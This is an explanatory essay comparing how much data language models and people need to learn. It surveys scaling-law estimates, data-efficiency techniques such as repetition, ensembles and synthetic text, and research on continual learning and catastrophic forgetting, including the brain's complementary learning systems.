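| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times | 4.1 times |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 times | 4.2 times |

Patel rounds the data saving from unlimited parameters to about a factor of ten, and a model the size of the brain would achieve only about half that saving. Both are very small compared with the difference in how much language models and people learn from, which is a factor of tens of thousands or more.

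The calculation assumes that the original model had the best balance of size and data. Developers often train smaller models on far more text than that balance requires, because small models are cheaper to run. With Besiroglu's constants, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same predicted error as an infinitely large one trained on about 90 billion, nearly 170 times less data. So some of the most striking ratios partly reflect a decision to keep the model small. This doesn't apply to the largest models on Patel's figures, which aren't small for the amount of data they use. The usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter gives 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion parameters, well within the range he estimates.

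It also assumes that the law has the right form. The Chinchilla law treats the effects of size and data as separate. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that this is wrong, and that the law's errors were largest for models with unusually much or little data for their size. Their replacement raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power. That power cancels out of the derivation above, so the same formula for the saving applies, and their fitted exponents give a saving of 2.6 to 8.6 times. Fitting the Chinchilla law to the same runs gives about 4 to 14 times.

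No version comes near a thousand, but all of them extrapolate far beyond the experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the law's recommended balance of model size and data, but that is a much easier test than predicting the performance of an infinitely large model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its model's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the runs used to fit it. Besiroglu and colleagues had to set aside five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had unusually high errors they could not explain. A person with 200 million words and 100 trillion synapses is far below that, at 0.000002 words per synapse.

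Finally, the law covers only one kind of network, trained in one way to predict text. A synapse may do more or less than a parameter, and a different learning method could gain much more from extra size. The law is therefore good evidence that enlarging today's language models won't give them human data efficiency, but it doesn't show how much of that efficiency people get from having large brains.

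### Does the brain have a better learning algorithm?

Patel infers from the scaling law that people are on a different curve. If neither more parameters nor more prior knowledge makes today's models learn like people, the learning method is the likely explanation.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, reaches a similar view for different reasons. No general-purpose program can learn to drive the way a teenager does, and he takes this as a sign that nobody knows how to write one, though he accepts that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with all of a car company's data is misleading. He also lists visible differences between the brain and a language model. The brain keeps learning, it plans with a world model, and the small circuits of its cortex look nothing like a language model's layers.

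Byrnes goes further and guesses that the right algorithm would need very little hardware. In 2025 he suggested that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to both train and run a system that thinks as well and as fast as a person.

One objection is that most known methods for saving data use more computation on each example. A system can go over the same text several times, write variations on it, or practise inside a world model. A larger network also does more computation for each token. Until recently, developers had little reason to use these methods, because fresh text was plentiful and computing power was scarce. The gap in data needs may partly reflect those conditions, and closing it could require larger data centres, the opposite of what Byrnes expects.

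Byrnes doesn't consider imagined practice a fair answer to the comparison with people. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned from some 40 million games against itself. Even if it had played all but a hundred of them inside a learned model of the game, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how the program learns. No human player could play that many games, even in their head.

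By a rough count, extra computation is not an obvious explanation for how people manage with so little data. The Transmitter's essay puts the firing rate of neurons in the cortex at about 0.1 spikes a second. If all 100 trillion synapses carried signals at that rate, they would carry about 6 × 10^21 signals by a person's 18th birthday. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^25 operations. Each signal in the brain would have to be worth more than 6,000 operations for the totals to match. Nobody knows how many operations a signal is worth, and some parts of the brain fire much faster than the cortex.

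This supports the idea that the brain has a better algorithm, but it doesn't show that engineers could use it. The brain's method may depend on things that cells do easily and computer chips do not, such as changing trillions of connections independently where the signals arrive. The case for a better algorithm also depends heavily on ruling out other explanations, and nobody has managed to measure the main one, prior knowledge, outside simple games.

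### What remains unexplained

How much of the difference is left to explain depends on the skill. For everyday grammar it may not be much, since small models now learn most of it from about as many words as a child encounters. With the right priors, a machine can learn a new video game almost as fast as a person, but someone has to supply those priors in a usable form. It is still unclear how children acquire priors that work in a kitchen, a playground and a game that wasn't designed to fit those priors.

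The difference in data needs is hardest to explain when an adult learns a new profession. Evolution can't have prepared a trainee for tax law, and a pretrained model has read far more about it than the trainee has. The larger human brain might account for a factor of four or five. Yet the trainee gains a lasting skill from a few worked cases, while the model needs thousands of attempts before its weights change in the right way. Nobody has identified what happens in the trainee's brain that makes the difference. Whatever part of that mechanism people inherit has to fit within the genome's 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body.

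## How far can machine learning cut its data needs without help from neuroscience?

Engineers don't need to know what happens in a trainee's brain if they can make their own methods data-efficient enough. They had little reason to try while new text was plentiful and computing power was scarce.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold a year. To keep model size and data in balance, a developer with four times the computing power would double both. After five years, that developer would want 32 times as much text, but the web would have only 16% more. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that high-quality text will be close to running out by 2028.

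### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest way to reduce the data needed is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text were nearly as good as the same number of tokens of fresh text. Four passes therefore cut the data needed by almost a factor of four without extra computation, because the model processes the same number of tokens either way. The benefit fell off quickly after four passes.

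Kim and colleagues found that training repeatedly on the same text eventually makes a model worse. They took 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as Patel's 18-year-old has taken in, and asked how good a model they could train on it with unlimited computing power. After enough passes the models began to overfit: they kept improving on the text they had seen but got worse on new text. Making the model larger didn't solve this, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

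The remedy was much stronger regularisation, meaning methods that discourage a network from memorising. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if many examples, not just one oddly worded sentence, keep pushing it up. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger weight decay, bigger models were reliably better, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what the standard method would achieve with 2.1 times as much text.

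They then trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and the documents in a different order, and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble may help because each network learns some of the useful patterns in the data and misses others. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

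An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but its output can be used to train a single model, a process called distillation. Kim and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of its total size.

Kim and colleagues got their most striking result by training an existing Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. But the 73-billion-token model used an earlier project's settings, and better settings and repetition of the data alone raised a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. Part of the 17.5-fold reduction is therefore probably due to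 the inefficiency of the old settings.

The NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest run by the research company Q Labs, takes the same approach further. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and as much computing power as they like. In March 2026, Q Labs announced a tenfold saving in data, reporting that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens (*NanoGPT Slowrun*, 2026).

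In June, *q0*, by Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Q Labs, raised the figure to 12.9. Their method saves a copy of the model every two passes, then restarts training with large changes to the weights so that the next copy differs. Each new copy learns from the actual next word and from the probabilities the previous copy gave to all the other words. If the text has "couch", for example, those probabilities may show that "sofa" would have been a sensible guess. At the end, a program uses separate text to set how much weight each copy's predictions get.

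These methods use a lot of computation for so little text. Before q0, the best ensemble of Mandal and colleagues had eight models with 1.8 billion parameters, each trained for 32 passes. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a conventional run on a billion tokens would use a model with 50 million parameters. The ensemble used about 900 times as much computation as that run, but only about a tenth of the data. The new method gets the same result with less than a quarter of the ensemble's computation, but its returns also diminish. Going from 256 passes to 960 raised the data saving only from about 12 times to 12.9 times.

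### Making new training material

A developer can have a model write more training text instead of repeating the existing text. The best-known method that doesn't depend on a stronger model comes from *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, the developer first searches the training text for pairs of related documents, then trains a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. The model then writes companions to documents from the original collection, and the developer adds these to the training data. Given a recipe for bread, the model might write a column on why home baking goes wrong.

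Yang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens in this way. It did better than a model trained on the same number of tokens by repeating the original text, and achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much real text. Each extra token is worth less than the one before, so this is less than a twelvefold saving. If test scores followed the Chinchilla law's data term, 60% of that improvement would correspond to roughly four times as much text. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to find the pairs and write the new documents.

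A simpler method is to rewrite the text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, a follow-up to their earlier experiments, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a Llama 3.1 model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. Adding these versions cut the data needed by a factor of 1.48. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the factor to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part of the original leads to the next raised it to 1.80. But Llama 3.1 had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and some of what it learned may have got into the rewritten text. The researchers expect the method to work with a rewriter trained only on the same text, given enough computation, but they have not shown this.

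Lee and colleagues trained language models on data containing no language before training them on ordinary text. The data came from cellular automata, which are grids where each cell changes according to the cells around it. The grids had 12 by 12 cells and ten possible symbols, and a small random network set a new rule for each sequence. To predict the next grid, a model has to work out the rule from the earlier ones, which gives it practice at in-context learning. After a warm-up on 164 million tokens of this data, models needed 1.3 to 1.6 times less training to match the final quality of models without the warm-up. It also worked better than a warm-up on ten times as much ordinary text.

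This looked like an easy way to give a model a useful prior, but newer experiments cast doubt on it. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the tests and also found a benefit, with 5.4% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. But changing the scale of the random numbers that part of the network starts with improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the automata then no longer made a difference. The models also lost what they had learned from the automata once they began training on text.

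With only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, the warm-up helped even a well-prepared model, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. When Stern and colleagues included the warm-up's computation in the total, extra passes over the text gave a lower error than the warm-up did. Their models had at most 900 million parameters, and Lee and colleagues saw larger gains at 3 billion than at 1.6 billion, so the dispute isn't settled. The result at 50 to 100 million tokens may matter more for a comparison with people, because a child hears about that much language.

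### Two hours of Atari

The savings have been much larger in games. DeepMind's 2015 program, which made old Atari games a standard test, played each game for about 38 days. A later test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, beats the human average on this test.

The program learns a world model of each game and uses it to plan. Before each move, it samples several possible actions, simulates what would follow, drops the less promising ones and uses its remaining simulations on the others. It also goes back over recordings of its earlier play with its improved model and works out what it should have done. It can therefore learn from the same two hours of play several times, but this takes far more computation for each second of play.

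On a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1, EfficientZero V2 has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. A few runaway wins raise the mean. In Demon Attack, for instance, it scores about 23,000 points against a person's 2,000. It beats people on 15 games and loses on 11, some of them by a huge margin:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |
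| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |

It mostly wins fast arcade games that award points every few seconds, so even a short session gives it many clues about what works. It tends to lose where points are rare and depend on a long series of earlier actions, as in Private Eye, or where the player has to explore a maze systematically, as in Alien and Ms. Pac-Man. Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, requires patience. A world model can get more out of a program's experience, but it can't supply a reward the program has never come across. A person has some idea where to look because of the kind of prior knowledge that Dubey and colleagues tested.

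The large saving depends on conditions that most kinds of work lack. An Atari game has few possible actions and an unambiguous score. Nobody has built a world model general enough to let a language model practise a whole profession in this way.

### What the savings add up to

For text, the measured savings are much more modest.

| Method | Saving in text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four passes over the text | almost 4 times | None compared with fresh text |
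| Strong weight decay and a larger model | 2.1 times | A model 140 times the usual size for the amount of text |
| The same, with an ensemble | 3.75 times | Five such models |
| q0 | 12.9 times | 960 passes with a very large model |
| Rewritten documents | 1.5 to 1.8 times | Up to 32 new versions of each document, and an outside model to write them |
| Warm-up on automata | 1.3 to 1.6 times (disputed) | 164 million extra tokens |

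These factors can't be multiplied together. The 3.75 already includes the 2.1, and q0 combines repetition, weight decay, ensembling and distillation, so its 12.9 overlaps with the rows above it. q0 also uses a model far larger than usual for the amount of training text, so its 12.9 already includes most of the data saving that the Chinchilla law allows from increasing model size.

Savings combine best when they come from different sources. In experiments, rewriting documents still helped when combined with an ensemble. Training a new model on the output of a single model of the same size also helps on its own, but it added nothing to an ensemble, perhaps because both methods capture the same patterns that a single model misses. If we generously assume that the savings from repetition, ensembling, rewriting and automata are independent, they multiply to 4 × 3.75 × 1.8 × 1.6, or about 43-fold.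 Multiplying q0's figure by the saving from rewriting gives 23-fold.

A 40-fold saving would cut Llama 3.1's training text from 75,000 times an 18-year-old's language input to about 2,000 times, and Llama 4 Scout's from 200,000 times to 5,000. Part of the remaining difference reflects the breadth of the models' knowledge, but models still perform worse than people when the amount of text is similar. The best q0 ensemble was trained hundreds of times on half as many words as an 18-year-old has taken in. It correctly answered 49% of the questions on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

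It is also uncertain how much of the saving would remain at the scale of commercial models. Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the savings from regularisation and ensembles would stay about the same with more data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) studied repetition and paraphrasing instead, and found that computation becomes a poorer substitute for data as models and training sets grow. Its largest model had 600 million parameters, and both studies used far fewer than the trillions of tokens on which companies now train.

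### The firms betting on a larger jump

Some researchers think savings of this size show that the basic method has to change, and investors have given them a great deal of money. Flapping Airplanes, which Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith founded in San Francisco in late 2025, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company is considering new training goals and perhaps a replacement for gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights. It takes inspiration from the brain without trying to copy it.

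Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October, at a valuation of $6 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the company has no product yet. Part of Asher Spector's case for the company in October was that demand for AI will outgrow the supply of chips as well as data, and that even 10% more performance per chip would be very valuable. The company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. This work could make the company a good business without bringing machines any closer to human data efficiency.

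Core Automation, the company of former senior OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. The Decoder reports that Tworek was seeking $500 million to $1 billion in funding, and that he left OpenAI because this kind of basic research was no longer a priority there.

The size of these investments is not evidence that either company will succeed. GV, one of Flapping Airplanes' main investors, says in *Better Wings* that it invested because of the founders' talent and its belief that bigger computing clusters won't be enough. It offers no experimental result. Reaching Tworek's goal would be a far greater advance than anything the Slowrun has produced. Even so, after a hundredfold cut in its training data, Llama 3.1 would still be trained on 750 times as much language as an 18-year-old has taken in.

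## Why do AI models not keep learning after training, and would the brain's solution help?

Nearly all language models stop learning when their developer releases them, and even a model that learns from very little data could stop then. The developer trains the weights, freezes them and gives every user the same model. If a user corrects the model in March, it will make the same mistake in April unless other software has stored the correction and adds it to the model's input.

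Developers have some reasons to prefer models that don't keep learning after training. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, points out that users could easily teach a model to be racist if it updated itself after every chat. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests might no longer be valid if a model changed after testing. Developers also lack a reliable way to keep models learning. Further training tends to erase old skills, and enough of it can make a network worse at learning new ones.

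### How new training erases old skills

A tiny network could predict café bills using two weights, one for coffee and one for cake. It multiplies each weight by the number of that item ordered and adds the results. In its first task, every customer orders one coffee and pays $3. Training sets the coffee weight to 3 and leaves the cake weight at 0.

In the second task, every customer orders a coffee and a cake and pays $5. The network predicts $3, which is $2 too low. Both weights affect the bill equally, so the training program raises both by the same amount, until the coffee weight is 4 and the cake weight is 1. The network then predicts the new bills correctly, but it now predicts $4 for a coffee on its own.

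Weights of 3 and 2 would have got both tasks right. Training did not find them because the second task never gave the price of a coffee alone. If the program now alternates between the two kinds of bill, the weights move to 3 and 1, then 3.5 and 1.5, then 3 and 1.5, and so on towards the correct prices. So the network can handle both tasks, and it forgets the first because training on it stops when the second begins.

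Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989 with a network that learned to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums that add one to a single digit, such as 4 + 1, until it got all of them right. It then trained on the 17 sums that add two. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, 1% after ten and zero after 15.

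People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but much more gradually. In a standard experiment, they learn a list of word pairs such as "table–street", then a second list that pairs the same first words with different partners. After learning the second list well, they can still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost essentially the whole first list before it got any pair from the second right.

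Such forgetting isn't always as complete as it looks. Some networks that fail every question about an old task can relearn it very quickly, so part of the knowledge was still in the weights. Animals may not all be immune to such forgetting either. French reports that rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They adjusted no faster to the last change than to the one before, as if the original training had left no trace. But rats that had learned both intervals in the same period could switch between them quickly.

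Pretraining may not protect language models from forgetting. Transformer cites some evidence that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones. In small networks of the early 1990s, forgetting disappeared in very regular subjects if the network had already trained on a random sample of the material, because new examples then resembled old ones.

### How networks lose the ability to learn

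Forgetting is different from loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) measured this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 classes to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 small images, going through them 250 times, and tested it on 200 others. They never went back to earlier tasks, so forgetting couldn't lower the score. The tasks didn't get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

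The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixels, and some were worse.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise pictures, adding five classes at a time until it had 100, and let it keep practising the old ones. Its earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind networks trained from scratch on the same pictures, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. A simulated ant learned to walk by trial and error, but after 20 million training steps it failed every attempt, although nothing in its world had changed.

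In these networks, many units had gone dormant, meaning they hardly ever responded to anything, and others had become near copies of each other. A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond to many different things and training has a lot to build on, but long training reduces this variety.

Restoring a little randomness is enough to prevent the decline. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, finds the units that contribute least to the network's output and resets a few of them with random weights. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's output. Weight decay, which Kim and colleagues used to help models learn more from limited text, also helped in many cases.

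Dohare and colleagues developed their method without studying neurons. They trace it to programs that generate and test features, beginning with Pandemonium in 1959, and compare it to variation and selection in evolution.

Nobody knows how much loss of plasticity would matter for a large language model, because a systematic study would require thousands of very expensive training runs. In a cheaper test with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, though even the largest lost some. The problem may not appear over a small number of tasks, so a company that updates a model a few times before replacing it may never see it. It probably would appear in a model meant to learn every day for ten years.

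### The brain's two learning systems

The best-known account of how the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting is the theory of complementary learning systems. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed that the brain has one system that learns quickly and another that learns slowly. The hippocampus, a small structure deep inside the brain, can store an event after a single experience. The neocortex, which holds general knowledge and skills, changes its connections only slightly each time. The hippocampus later replays the event to the neocortex many times, mixed with other experiences, so the neocortex can absorb it without losing existing knowledge. This mixing helps the neocortex in the same way that alternating between the two kinds of bill helped the café network.

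Part of the evidence comes from a patient known as HM, who lost large parts of the hippocampal system on both sides of his brain in an operation. Afterwards he could barely form new memories of events, and he had lost his memories from the weeks or months before the surgery. But his intelligence and older memories seemed intact, as if the older memories had already moved elsewhere. Patients like him can still learn some skills through repeated practice, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror.

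Animal experiments support the idea that memories move. When researchers damaged the hippocampal system of rats within a day of an experience, the rats later behaved as if it had never happened. Rats that had the same damage after a longer delay remembered much more. If the memory had only been fading, they should have remembered less.

The theory owes a lot to a known failure of artificial neural networks. McClelland and colleagues took a network that had learned facts about plants and animals and taught it that penguins are birds that swim but can't fly. When it trained only on penguins, it learned about them quickly, but this badly disrupted what it had learned about other animals. When the researchers mixed penguins in with everything else, it learned more slowly but the damage was much smaller, so mixing old and new material already worked as a remedy in artificial networks. They concluded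 that a brain with only a slow, overlapping store would need a separate fast one.

*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) updated the theory with two decades of further evidence. An animal that meets a lion at a watering hole has to remember the place after one visit. The hippocampus can do this because it gives each experience its own distinct pattern of active neurons, even if two experiences are similar. Seeing the watering hole again reactivates the rest of the pattern, including the part that represents the lion.

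Researchers have recorded replay in rats. Some hippocampal neurons fire when a rat is in a particular place, and during rest and sleep they fire again in the same order, about 20 times faster. When researchers disrupted the bursts of activity that carry these replays, the rats' memories did not become as well established. Replay is also more likely to include places where the rat found a reward, and it sometimes joins parts of different journeys into a route the rat has never taken.

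The update also corrected the original theory by recognising that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. The trainee who picks up a point of tax law from a few cases may depend on this, but engineers can't yet work out from the theory how to reproduce it. Kumaran and colleagues also leave open which old memories the brain mixes in with a new one. It might replay recent experiences or only related ones, or the neocortex might generate typical examples from what it has learned.

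### What AI took from memory research

DeepMind's 2015 Atari program stored recent moments of play in a replay buffer and trained on random samples of them, so that a long stretch in one part of a game would not dominate its learning. Kumaran, who worked at DeepMind, told R&D World that complementary learning systems theory had inspired parts of the program, and he compared the buffer to the hippocampus. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay for learning programs in 1992, three years before McClelland and colleagues published the theory.

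Replay works, but the learner has to store old data and keep training on it. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues considered this impractical for many tasks and looked for a way to protect old skills inside the weights instead.

They took their idea from mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow, and they stay enlarged for months while it learns other things. If researchers selectively shrink those synapses again, the mouse loses the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues made an artificial version called elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, the training program estimates how important each weight is to that task. While the network learns task B, the program minimises

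L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (w_i − w*_i)²

L_B is the error on task B, w_i is the current value of a weight, and w*_i is its value at the end of task A. F_i measures how sensitive the network's output on task A is to that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The sum runs over all the weights. The effect is like a spring pulling each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more to task A.

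In the café network, the bills for coffee alone depend only on the coffee weight, so that weight gets a stiff spring and the cake weight gets none. During the second task, coffee stays at $3 and cake rises to $2, the correct prices. Equal springs on both weights would produce a compromise, such as $3.67 for coffee and $0.67 for cake, and make both kinds of bill wrong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then created a new task by scrambling the pixels in the same way in every image, and repeated this several times. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. When every weight was held equally strongly to its old value, the network had too little freedom to learn the new ones. With elastic weight consolidation, it did well on both old and new tasks. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated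 this type of experiment and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly slows new learning.

The Atari test was harder. A program had to learn ten games in turn, scoring 1 for each game it played at human level. With ordinary training, the total never reached 1 out of 10, because learning each new game wiped out the program's skill at the last. With elastic weight consolidation, the program could play several games, but it also needed a module to recognise which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game, and separate replay buffers. An office assistant's work doesn't divide into ten games with clear boundaries, so a program learning that work would have much more trouble deciding which skill to protect and when.

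### Would notes and retraining be enough?

If weights are so hard to update safely, developers could leave them alone and give the model a better external memory. Patel considered and rejected this idea in his June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. He rated their work five out of ten and complained that it didn't improve. An employee who started at that level would learn from feedback, notice small improvements and be much better after six months.

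He compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. One student tries to play and makes a mistake, and the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play, and also fails. No one learns to play from the notes, however good they become.

Patel acknowledges that models do learn within a session. When he writes an essay with one, the model's first few paragraphs are bad, but after he has rewritten some of them it starts to make good suggestions. It loses what it learned when the session ends. Some coding tools summarise a long session so the model can continue from there, but he has seen a model undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does, in any white-collar work.

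Several people in AI disagreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expected that larger systems with more context would eventually behave as if they learned the way people do. On this view, a model needs a long input, a searchable store of notes and a new version every few months.

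The size of a model's context window (the maximum length of its input) may not be the main obstacle. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 2 million words, or some 2.7 million tokens, in six months of eight-hour working days. Several companies offer models with context windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, so a model could hold a large share of those words at once. Its own reasoning and any video would fill the window much faster, though, and a model may not use the right sentence at the right time even when the conversation is in its input.

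The saxophone comparison also somewhat understates how useful notes can be. Each student in the story is a beginner, while a model given a page of notes can already write, program and follow complicated instructions. Much of what a new employee learns is easy to write down, such as which client hates phone calls. Notes work badly for skills that experts can't explain, such as judging when to cut a scene, and Patel's video editors are paid for this kind of skill.

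GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support both sides. Consistent with Patel's argument, the model did much worse when it could carry forward only its written notes. But with better memory software, it got a nearly perfect score without any change to its weights.

Frequent retraining can teach every copy of a model about a new programming language, but not how one firm's editor likes her captions, unless the firm trains its own version. As one reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out, the firm would then have to repeat that training whenever the developer released a better model.

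### Can a model learn by imitation how to keep learning?

Steven Byrnes, who suspects that the brain has a much better learning algorithm, has a more basic objection. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, readers summarised him as arguing that pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate human writing, can't produce a continual learner, and that a system has to learn continually from the start. One of them quotes a more careful sentence from Byrnes, who sets aside whether changes to later stages of training could produce real continual learning, though he believes they couldn't.

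Training a model to copy what learners write doesn't give it a place to keep what it learns. Suppose a model trains on the notebooks of thousands of mathematicians. It may learn to write like a student or like a professor. But to imitate one student's next ten years, it would have to work out new ideas, remember them and build on them. The student's brain does this by changing its connections. The model's connections are fixed after training, so by the tenth year, everything from the first nine has to fit into its input.

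This seems right as a description of frozen models. But in-context learning shows that imitation can produce a limited kind of learner. Language models acquired this ability while learning to predict text, without anyone programming it in. Byrnes's argument therefore has to be about how much learning a model can accumulate this way, and whether it can build on that learning for years.

Language models also no longer learn only by imitation. Another reader objected that a model's weights keep changing throughout reinforcement learning, and that it acquires skills it didn't copy from anyone. This learning stops because the company chooses to end training. The training program does the learning, not the model, but a continual learner might need only a training program that keeps running without doing much damage. Several research groups have begun to test whether such a program can be added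 to a model that began as an imitator.

### Changing the weights after release

The most common approach is to leave the original weights unchanged and train new ones beside them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this with a small set of extra weights. Google lets business customers adjust its Gemini models this way. LoRA takes little compute and works well for small changes, but Transformer reports that it can't handle large changes of skill.

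*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta, tries to confine each change to a small part of the network. Its model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few for each token. When the model learns a new fact, the training program updates only the slots that the model uses much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on older general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when all the weights were trained on the same facts and 71% with LoRA. French had proposed a similar remedy in the early 1990s. He reduced forgetting by making fewer units respond to each example, though the networks then generalised somewhat less well.

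The kind of training also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples, even when both teach the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens answers the model could already give, while examples written by someone else can pull it much further from its old behaviour. The size of this shift, measured on the new task, predicted well how much the model forgot. Companies already use a lot of reinforcement learning, so they may be getting some of this protection unintentionally.

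Test-time training goes further and changes weights while the model is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), by Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, describes a model that adjusts part of its network as it reads a long document, by training on the prediction of each next token. Its earlier training includes this process, so that its starting weights adapt well. A version with 3 billion parameters used long inputs as well as a standard model did, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But it was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text. It also starts each new document from the same weights, so the method handles long inputs more efficiently but doesn't yet let a model keep learning over months.

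Byrnes could fairly say that this model was trained for continual learning from the start. But it used ordinary machine learning and text prediction, so even if such training is necessary, it doesn't obviously require an algorithm from the brain.

Google has taken more from psychology and neuroscience. Its Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small memory network that changes its own weights when the input is surprising, while the main network stays frozen. Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published in November 2025, divides a network into layers that change at different speeds. Fast layers adapt immediately, while slow ones preserve older knowledge. Fast and slow brain waves, which coordinate distant areas of the brain, inspired this arrangement. Their test model, HOPE, did better than standard models on several benchmarks.

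That is still far from a model that learns a job. HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in realistic settings. Behrouz himself doubted that the method would be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and probably just made the model forget a little less. He also pointed out that people still have to prepare the training data for all these systems. A real continual learner would have to work out for itself what problem it faces and which of its experiences are worth learning from.

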